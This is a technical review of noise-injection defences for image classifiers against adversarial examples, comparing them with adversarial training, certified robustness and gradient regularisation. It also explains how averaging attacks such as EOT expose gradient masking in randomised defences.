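# Noise Injection as a Defence against Adversarial Examples, Compared with Adversarial Training, Certified Robustness and Gradient Regularisation

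## Adversarial examples, defence families and two ways to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then returns a different label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended networks, already put the number of papers on the effect above 3,000.

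Noise injection is a family of defences that add random values to a network's input, its weights or its activations (the intermediate values that its layers compute). There are three alternative families. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss where a small change in the input would change that loss a lot. Deterministic certification calculates bounds on the network's output to prove, for some inputs, that no small change can alter the label.

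An attacker searches for inputs that make a network fail, rather than adding noise at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly. A network that copes well with random noise may therefore still fail under attack, so a defence based on noise needs some further reason to work.

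### The threat model

Every claim of robustness rests on a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, the changes open to the attacker and what the attacker knows about the defence. The goal here is any wrong label. (In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder.) Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the rest down formally. A network g gives each input a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Take an image x that g correctly puts in class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if

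argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c, with d(x, z) ≤ ε, and z a valid image.

The distance d is nearly always a norm of the difference z − x, and ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, the RobustBench leaderboards set the budget at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than 8 levels on the original scale. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the change or spread it out, for example by changing only one value by about 127 levels or every value by a little over 2.

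The two budgets allow very different sets of images. An attacker who moves every value by the full 8 levels makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) compares an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume and shows that their overlap shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The paper's bound on the shared volume is about 98% in two dimensions and roughly one part in ten trillion in 3,072 dimensions (the far smaller figure it tabulates for CIFAR does not seem to follow from the bound). Volume is only a rough guide, since attackers do not pick points uniformly from a ball. Still, robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in the other. This complicates later comparisons, because adversarial training results are mostly reported in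 ℓ∞ and the best-known noise certificate is in ℓ2.

Neither norm describes a real attacker well, since one might rotate the image or put a sticker on the road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but argue that norm budgets are precise enough to test and that a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model too. Robustness within a norm budget does not ensure robustness to more realistic attacks.

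Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the network, its weights and a full description of the defence. Carlini and colleagues apply the reasoning used in cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a key secret. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could find it by comparing the observed output with the expected one, and then subtract it. Noise injection is therefore compatible with the white-box assumption, because the attacker knows everything about the noise except the values that will be drawn next.

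A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and search by trial, using either the class scores or just the final label that the model returns. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) lists a third way to attack a model from outside, which is to train a surrogate network, run a white-box attack on it and hope that the adversarial examples transfer. Some noise defences aim to stop only query-based attackers. That is a legitimate aim, but achieving it does not show that a defence resists white-box attacks, whereas robustness against a white-box attacker also covers query-based ones.

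### PGD and AutoAttack

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss L, a measure of how wrong the output is. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update for the ℓ∞ budget:

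xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value at the current image xₜ, and y is the true label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the budget, and in practice also keeps it within the valid colour range. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and Π scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer.

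Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget, since different starting points lead to different local maxima of the loss. To train on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 levels, they take 7 steps of 2 levels each, and their hardest test uses 20 steps. Four such steps are enough to move a colour value from its original to the edge of the budget, so the remaining steps let the attacker change direction as the gradient changes.

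PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In an example from Croce and Hein, a network is so confident in the correct class that the computer rounds the input gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can produce this effect, which is called gradient masking. It raises the measured robustness without changing any predicted label or removing any adversarial example.

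Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures rarer without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations. Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, checks at set points whether the loss is still climbing often enough, and if not halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. This loss divides the correct class's lead over the target class by the spread among the top scores, so that multiplying the scores by a constant changes nothing.
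- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a query-based attack that uses random search and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The RobustBench evaluation runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from published papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, and in 13 of them the difference was over ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its own robustness measurements. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, can reduce robust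 accuracy further, and Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without one as fundamentally flawed.

Randomised networks need a modified version. Croce and Hein average each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation, and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. They drop FAB because it returns images right at the boundary between classes, where a fresh draw of noise easily undoes the change. RobustBench does not admit randomised classifiers. It questions whether averaging is always enough and raises the more basic problem that the same image may get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy does not mean quite the same thing. Croce and Hein instead report a mean over five runs.

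### Three counts from 100 images

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note, so in practice people bound it from above and below.

Suppose a network classifies 100 CIFAR-10 images and the perturbation budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ (the counts here are invented). The network labels 90 of the unperturbed images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 38 of those 90, leaving 52 images and a robust accuracy of 52%. With the same network and budget, a certification method proves for 30 images that the label is correct and that no perturbation within the budget can change it, so certified accuracy is 30%.

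The 38 images with adversarial examples are known not to be robust, and the 30 certified images are known to be robust. Both the attack and the proof failed on another 22, so the true figure lies between 30% and 52%. A stronger attack can lower the 52% to no less than 30%, and a tighter proof can raise the 30% to no more than 52%. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate and certified accuracy a lower bound.

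The gap of 22 may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both, and the three counts do not show which. We therefore cannot assume that these images are hidden failures, or that they are probably safe. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues think that certificates are usually the looser of the two bounds, especially when the network was not trained for certification. That is a reasonable default for ordinary networks, but it is less reliable for a noise defence, where the attack may be too weak.

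The bracket also holds only for one network, one norm and one budget. A second network with a robust accuracy of 60% and no certificate may be better or worse than the first. Results in different norms are not directly comparable either. A proof that covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, about 2.3/255. To cover all ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255, an ℓ2 proof needs a certified radius (the distance within which the label provably stays the same) of 1.74.

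### Four families, with one method in two of them

| Family | What the defender does | Extra cost in use | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Adds random values to input, activations or weights | None if the noise is only in training; up to many passes per image | Attack; proof in the case of randomised smoothing |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples made afresh at each step | None; training is several times dearer | Attack |
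| Gradient regularisation | Adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss | None | Attack |
| Deterministic certification | Bounds every output that the budget allows, and usually trains the network to keep the bounds tight | Depends on the bounding method | Proof |

Randomised smoothing is both a noise-injection defence and a certified defence. It feeds the network many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common label. The size of the majority gives a radius around the input within which that label cannot change. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the majority vote, and not to the base classifier, so an attack on the base classifier alone cannot give an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness.

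The bound that smoothing proves also holds only with high probability. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security that certificates provide, distinguishes such methods from exact ones, which propagate intervals through the network. Exact methods restrict the architecture and require large changes to training, whereas smoothing works with almost any network because it changes only the inputs and outputs. Chistyakova and Pautov note that smoothing needs a lot of computation at inference, and warn that certified methods in general can lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

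### Where the noise enters, and when

Authors disagree on what noise injection is. Araujo and colleagues define it as adding noise to the input at inference, while *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes random-noise methods as perturbing the training samples. Both fit the broad sense of the term, and the disagreement is a reason to classify each defence by where and when it adds noise.

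Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, sort randomised defences by whether the randomness is applied to inputs, intermediate features or parameters. Their own method does not fit neatly into this scheme. They lower the graphics processor's supply voltage during training, which causes small arithmetic errors in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. The trained network then runs at normal voltage, without faults or randomness. By contrast, the defence studied in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) leaves training unchanged and adds noise to hidden features while the network is in use.

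| Defence | Where the noise enters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding of the image | Input | Inference only |
| Diffusion purification | Input, before a second model removes the noise | Inference only |
| Randomised smoothing | Input | Inference, and usually training as well |
| Randomised feature defence | Activations | Inference only |
| Parametric Noise Injection | Weights or activations, with learned strength | Both |
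| Undervolted training | All arithmetic | Training only |

When judging the evidence, when noise is injected matters more than where. If the noise stops when training ends, the deployed network is deterministic, AutoAttack applies to it unchanged, and any gain must come from the trained weights. If the noise appears only at inference, the weights are unchanged, and any protection must come from the randomness the attacker faces (or, in diffusion purification, from the model that cleans the image). If noise is present at both times, the two effects mix. The obvious way to separate them is to switch the noise off after training and attack again.

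The amount of noise added can also make a comparison unfair. More noise generally lowers clean accuracy, so a defence can look strong simply because its designer accepted a larger drop. The feature-noise study therefore tunes every defence to lose about the same clean accuracy, roughly 1% or 2%, before comparing robustness.

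## Parametric Noise Injection: learned noise in weights and activations

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the noise level during training. In earlier noise defences, the designer had to choose a level high enough to disrupt an attack but low enough to keep the network useful.

### Forerunners with hand-set noise

Gu and Rigazio proposed two of the first noise defences in 2014. L1 adds Gaussian noise to the input of a trained network, and L* adds it to the hidden layers as well. They released no code and did not specify which part of a hidden layer receives the noise, so Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh had to guess when they rebuilt the defences for *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They chose the weights. They also tested noise in the weights alone, and a majority vote over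 many noisy copies of the network.

The researchers tested VGG19, a large image classifier, on 35,104 ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly. They were surprised that plain input noise did best overall. With a noise standard deviation of about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 colour scale, the network kept more than 99% of its correct labels on unmodified images. Only the vote over many copies restored as many labels under attack, and it needed far more computation.

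However, Potdevin and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the undefended network before passing them through the noisy one. Many attacks of this kind, like FAB, leave the image just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily undoes the change. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adding noise to the input raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 85% when the attacker ignored the defence. But the noise no longer helped once the attacker pushed the image further past the boundary. An attacker who allowed for the noise and had unlimited steps could reduce accuracy to 0%, at least when the defender took the most common label over many noisy passes.

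Random Self-Ensemble, which Xuanqing Liu and three co-authors published in 2018, moved the noise inside the network and into training. It puts a noise layer before every convolution (a layer that slides small filters across its input) and keeps these layers active after training. Each pass draws new noise, so a single network behaves like a large collection of slightly different ones, and the defender averages the predictions of several passes. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others.

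Dziedzic and Krishnan doubt that the averaging helps against strong attacks. Combining passes improves the result under a weak attack, when most single passes are already right, but makes it worse when a strong attack causes most of them to be wrong. Rakin, He and Fan (2018) raise a different problem in *Parametric Noise Injection*. The best noise level probably differs from layer to layer, and tuning twenty or fifty levels by hand is impractical.

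### How training sets the noise level

PNI acts on a tensor v, which is an array of numbers such as the weights of one layer or the activations that the layer produces. On every pass through the network it replaces each entry vᵢ with

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α·ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries of v, so α sets the noise level relative to their spread. (The paper's formula for σ omits the square, which would make the sum under the root always zero.) At α's starting value of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation a quarter that of the weights it disturbs. All entries of a tensor share one α, so ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with about 270,000 parameters, gains only 20 parameters when the noise is added to its weights.

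Training adjusts α by gradient descent, just as it adjusts the weights. Once the computer has drawn the values ηᵢ, it treats them as constants, so a unit change in α changes ṽᵢ by ηᵢ. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂α = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ)·ηᵢ.

Gradient descent lowers α when the noise pushes the weights in a direction that raises the loss, because the sum is then positive, and raises α when the noise reduces the loss.

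On ordinary images, training pushes α towards zero. A network that fits its training data well has weights near a minimum of the loss, so a random change to them tends to raise the loss. To second order, the average rise is ½α²σ² times the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry of v. Near a minimum that sum is positive, so the average loss is lowest at α = 0. Rakin and colleagues similarly attribute the collapse of α to the network overfitting its training data. They also exempt α from weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, because it would push α towards zero too.

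The experimental results matched this prediction. After ordinary training of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, none of the 20 values of α exceeded 0.009, and accuracy under PGD was 0%.

PNI therefore depends on adversarial training. Its loss gives equal weight to an original image x and an adversarial version x̂:

L′ = ½·L(x) + ½·L(x̂).

Both images go through the noisy network. PGD generates x̂ anew during training, in seven steps, and the noise has to stay on while PGD runs. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off only during PGD, one α rose to 5.856 and the other 19 fell to nearly zero. The resulting network was 71.00% accurate on clean images and 18.11% accurate under PGD. With the noise on throughout, α settled between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers and at or below 0.033 in all the others. In this network, learning a separate noise level for each layer therefore put nearly all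 the noise near the input.

Adversarial images keep α from shrinking towards zero during training, while ordinary images do not. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which more noise strengthens the defence, less noise helps on clean images, and α settles somewhere between. Alternatively, α may stay up because noise disrupts this particular attack. PGD fits x̂ to the noise drawn while it runs, and the training step then evaluates x̂ under a new draw. A larger α makes the new draw differ more from the old ones, which can reduce the loss on x̂ even if the network has as many adversarial examples as before.

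### What the noise adds to adversarial training

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same 7-step PGD for testing. On ResNet-20, plain adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 83.84% and a robust accuracy of 39.14%. Adding PNI to the weights during adversarial training raised these to 84.89% and 45.94%, a gain of 6.8 points under attack. Robust accuracy was 43.83% with noise in the layer activations and 43.25% with noise on the input alone. Combining weight and activation noise gave at most 43.80%, less than weight noise alone.

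Rakin and colleagues then tested the same trained networks with the noise off. The accuracy of the network with weight noise fell from 45.94% to 31.45% under PGD, while its clean accuracy rose slightly to 85.48%. Without noise, its trained weights are therefore 7.7 points less robust than those from plain adversarial training. Turning the noise on adds 14.5 points, so the network's net gain of 6.8 points comes from the noise and not from better weights.

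They repeated the comparison on deeper and wider networks. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, with PNI in the weights:

| Network | Plain adversarial training | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0 | 46.7 | 38.4 |
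| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

Rakin and colleagues present PNI as a regulariser, meaning that training with noise should make the network more robust even when the noise is turned off. With the noise off, only ResNet-56 does better than it does with plain adversarial training, and only by 1.5 points. In the other six cases the network does worse. The deficit shrinks in the larger networks, so regularisation might matter more at a larger scale than they tested. But the five trials behind each average seem to repeat the attack and not the training, so a difference of a point or two could easily be luck.

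Rakin and colleagues argue that the noise makes the network more robust rather than merely making PGD's gradients misleading. PGD beats a one-step attack, white-box attacks beat attacks transferred from another network, and a large enough perturbation budget brings accuracy down to 0%, as one would expect if the gradients were informative. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps. Accuracy levelled off at around 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training, whereas they say a defence that relied on misleading gradients should have failed as the steps accumulated. This gives their argument some support, since 100 steps use 100 different draws of the noise. However, each step takes only the sign of a gradient from a single draw, and they report no attack that averages the gradient over several draws before stepping.

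PNI was also tested against the Carlini–Wagner attack and ZOO, and its benefit was much clearer against ZOO. Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label. On the widest ResNet-20, the average change it needed was 1.97 both with and without PNI. On ResNet-18, a much larger network despite its name, PNI raised the average from 2.39 to 2.63. ZOO is a query-based attack that estimates the gradient from the class scores. It succeeded on close to 80% of images against plain adversarial training, 57.72% against weight noise and 50% against noise in both weights and activations. Fluctuating outputs make it much harder to estimate a gradient from small differences between them, so this result is only weak evidence of white-box robustness.

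*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) re-tested PNI with five attacks, allowing the network to decline to answer when its noisy predictions disagreed too much. The PNI network answered correctly under all five attacks for 25.31% of the images, compared with 44.03% for a conventional adversarially trained network that could decline when its confidence was low. Declining counts against a model here, so neither number is an ordinary robust accuracy. The PNI network's clean accuracy also matches the published ResNet-20 figure to the second decimal, which suggests that it was far smaller than the ResNet-18 it was compared with. The result does not confirm PNI's advantage, but the comparison is too uneven to rank the two methods fairly.

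### Noise in layers compared with noise in weights

Rakin and colleagues found weight noise better than activation noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan reached the opposite conclusion two years later. They compared Random Self-Ensemble (also called RobustNet) with noise in the parameters, using attacks that account for the randomness, including PGD with gradients averaged over the noise.

They first found that a network trained without noise tolerates very little of it in its weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely reduced clean accuracy but did not improve robustness, and at 0.02 the network's predictions were no better than chance. When the network was trained with the noise, it regained clean accuracy and could tolerate a level of 0.07, which improved robustness to attack but again reduced accuracy on clean images.

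Activations tolerate much more noise than weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute this to a network having about ten times as many activation values as weights, and to the activations being spread about ten times as widely, so a designer can add more noise before it overwhelms the signal. Adding noise before every convolution worked better than adding it before only the first or only the later ones. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise performed about equally well.

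They then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and compared four defences. Under PGD, plain adversarial training and PNI both did better than Random Self-Ensemble, as expected, since both had trained against PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Random Self-Ensemble beat plain adversarial training, while PNI matched plain adversarial training at most perturbation sizes and did slightly better only at large ones. Random Self-Ensemble combined with adversarial training did best in most cases.

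The disagreement with Rakin and colleagues is probably due to how the noise level is set. Rakin and colleagues learned α during training for both weight and activation noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned the layer noise by hand, and report that when they learned it as PNI does, the level usually dropped too far and the network became much less robust. If so, PNI's main selling point is a disadvantage for activation noise. Learning the level is convenient, but gradient descent picks a level that suits the training loss, which may not be the level that resists the strongest attack.

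Averaging the attack's gradient over ten draws cut the accuracy of Random Self-Ensemble by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and further draws added little. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the defence hides its gradients by randomising them, although this attack was not enough to defeat it. They found a similar problem with the Boundary attack, a query-based method that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original. Only about 20% of its starting images were still misclassified under new noise, so the attack overstates robustness.

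### Later methods

Several later methods refine where the noise goes or how training controls it. Adv-BNN, which is closely related to PNI, learns a separate mean and spread for every weight and trains them adversarially. Learn2Perturb, from 2020, builds directly on PNI. *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (Liu, Gagnon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method adds a regulariser for the noise distribution's parameters and gradually strengthens the noise during training.

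Addepalli and colleagues' feature-level stochastic smoothing confines the noise to a single layer near the output. For each image, the network produces a mean and a spread for 512 features, draws 100 random feature vectors from that distribution, classifies each and returns the most common label. Only the last layer runs 100 times, so the method adds only about 2% to the computation. Training is adversarial, with additional loss terms that keep the predictions stable across draws.

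Liu and colleagues build on the idea that a network needs exact values from only a few of its neurons. For each layer, they first approximate every activation using a random projection and 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little computation. They treat the largest values as essential and calculate those exactly, but keep the approximations for the rest. The approximation error serves as the noise. With 90% of neurons approximated, the method needs 82.6% fewer bit operations than the original network.

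In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (June 2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input image and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which smooths the image while preserving its sharp edges. They give a geometric argument for combining the two. Noise defeats an attack when the misclassified region around the adversarial image is a thin filament, because a random step usually leaves it, but noise fails when that region is a large ball. The filter pulls the image back towards natural images, but fails when the misclassified region reaches close to the original image. An attack that gets past one may therefore fail against the other.

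The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Each clean accuracy entry lists the baseline first and the defended network second.

| Defence and network | Clean accuracy | Baseline under attack | Defended, attack without averaging | Defended, attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble as re-run by Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 81.71 → 81.24 | 48.85 | 61.18 | Not reported |
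| Noise in 90% of neurons, ResNet-18 | 81.71 → 82.37 | 48.85 | 64.65 | Not reported |
| Feature-level smoothing, ResNet-18 | 80.58 → 77.68 | 49.80 | 51.00 | No drop in a separate PGD test |
| Noise and filters with adversarial training, WRN-28-4 | 87.44 → 86.32 | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| Noise and filters without adversarial training, EfficientNet-B0 | 74.5 → 67.9 | 0.2 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

The attack figures in the first, second and fourth rows come from AutoAttack, those in the third from an ensemble of six attacks, and those in the last from ℓ∞ gradient attacks. The baselines in the first four rows are adversarially trained.

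The largest gains measured without averaging deserve the most suspicion. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, Random Self-Ensemble kept 61.18% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 56.49% under the simpler 20-step PGD. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does, and it did on their deterministic baseline (48.85% against 52.53%). Its weaker result on Random Self-Ensemble probably means that the noise is interfering with the attack.

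Their own method has a similar warning sign. With 99% of neurons approximated, its lead over adversarial training under PGD grew from 22 points at a budget of 8/255 to 37 at 12/255 and 48 at 16/255. A real improvement might produce this pattern, but so would gradients that mislead the attacker at every budget. When noise in the essential neurons also raised accuracy under PGD, Liu and colleagues attributed the gain to obfuscated gradients, but they do not explain why the same would not apply to the other neurons.

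Averaging alone may not be an adequate test in that case. Liu and colleagues write that the random projection stays fixed once created, but they also describe the noise as random in both training and use. If the projection is fixed, the errors are the same on every pass and there is nothing to average out. The attacker's difficulty would then come from the 4-bit rounding and the abrupt switch between exact and approximate values, neither of which has a useful gradient. A convincing test would have to replace those steps with smooth substitutes.

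Addepalli and colleagues claim much less, and their result holds up better. Their network scored 50.64% with the random draws switched off. Sampling added only 0.36 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.83 points. In a separate test, accuracy was 54.00% under 100-step PGD and 54.60% when the attack averaged over 100 draws. Averaging did not help the attacker because the noise had so little effect. Most of the small improvement came from how they trained the network.

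For noise with filters, averaging cut the gain on the adversarially trained network from 9.0 points to 4.1. Without adversarial training, averaging roughly halved robust accuracy. Noise and filtering still reinforced each other under the averaged attack. Noise alone added 11.8 points and filtering alone added 1.0, while the combination added 18.7. Applying the filter before the noise gave a smaller gain of 14.9.

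Some of the remaining 4.1 points may still be illusory, because averaging accounts for the noise but not the filters. The WRN-28-4 network used 10 rounds of filtering in training and 50 at inference, and this much smoothing may weaken the gradient before it reaches the image.

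## How randomised defences fared under attacks that average out the noise

PGD raises the loss by following the input gradient, but a network with random noise has a different gradient on every pass. The attacker wants an image that the network will get wrong under new noise, so the attack should follow the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise rather than the gradient from a single pass.

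For each pixel value, the gradient from a single draw of the noise equals the average gradient plus a random error. The ℓ∞ version of PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so the error matters only if it flips the sign, which moves the pixel value a full step the wrong way. Suppose the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation ten times the size of the average gradient. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 30 draws raises this to 71%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

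### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) builds this averaging into PGD. At each step, the attacker:

1. draws m independent settings θ₁, …, θₘ of the defence's randomness;
2. computes the input gradient at the current image under each setting;
3. averages the m gradients;
4. takes an ordinary PGD step, using the average in place of a single gradient.

As a formula, this is

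xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θⱼ), y) ) ],

where f(x; θ) is the network's output when the randomness takes the value θ. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the sum estimates the gradient that the attacker wants, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. EOT needs only the distribution of the noise, which a white-box attacker knows. The cost is extra computation, since k steps with m draws each take k × m gradients.

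Some randomised defences also use operations that have no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Attackers handle these with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation returns roughly the image it was given, the approximation can be the identity function.

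### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence makes gradient masking unavoidable. Randomness at inference is one cause. Others are operations without a correct gradient, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They list five results that should arouse suspicion:

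- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack got stuck.
- A query-based or transferred attack beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to 0%.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
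- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

A noise defence can pass all five checks even when masking accounts for much of its score. Noise also disrupts query-based attacks, as ZOO's results against PNI showed, so the white-box attack may outperform them even when both are weak. A gradient that is right only slightly more often than it is wrong can still reduce accuracy to 0% if the budget is large enough. Rakin and colleagues offered PNI's drop to 0% accuracy as evidence that it does not mask its gradients.

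### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, though without proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step and fixed a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255.

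Random resizing and padding scales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at random on a black square 331 pixels wide. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' own attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and overfitted to it, leaving the network 32.8% accurate. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network on ten passes out of ten.

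Another group proposed several image transformations, including random cropping and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. They considered it crucial that the attacker could not see the random choices. EOT combined with BPDA also reduced the accuracy of their strongest version to 0%.

Only two of the nine defences showed no obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness. The other, a variant that needs less computation, kept 15% at about half that budget.

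### Averaging the wrong thing

By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences. Several of these used randomness, and their designers had often tried to account for it in their own attacks but averaged at the wrong step.

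Mixup Inference blends the input with other randomly chosen images, giving the input a weight of 60%, and averages the class scores over 15 blends. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. But averaging perturbations from several failed attacks rarely produces an effective perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the whole blending procedure inside each gradient computation and chose new images at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same adversarially trained network achieves without the defence.

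ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack from many points, but computed the gradient at each step from a single random draw. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws, accuracy dropped from 35% to 15%, or from 50% to 32% for a version that also used adversarial training. The same architecture with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak against the random reconstruction to produce hard examples.

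Some of the robustness that ME-Net retained came from its weights. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained classifier directly, without the random step, and could not get its accuracy below 10%, even though this version's training included no adversarial examples. Training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier slightly more robust by itself.

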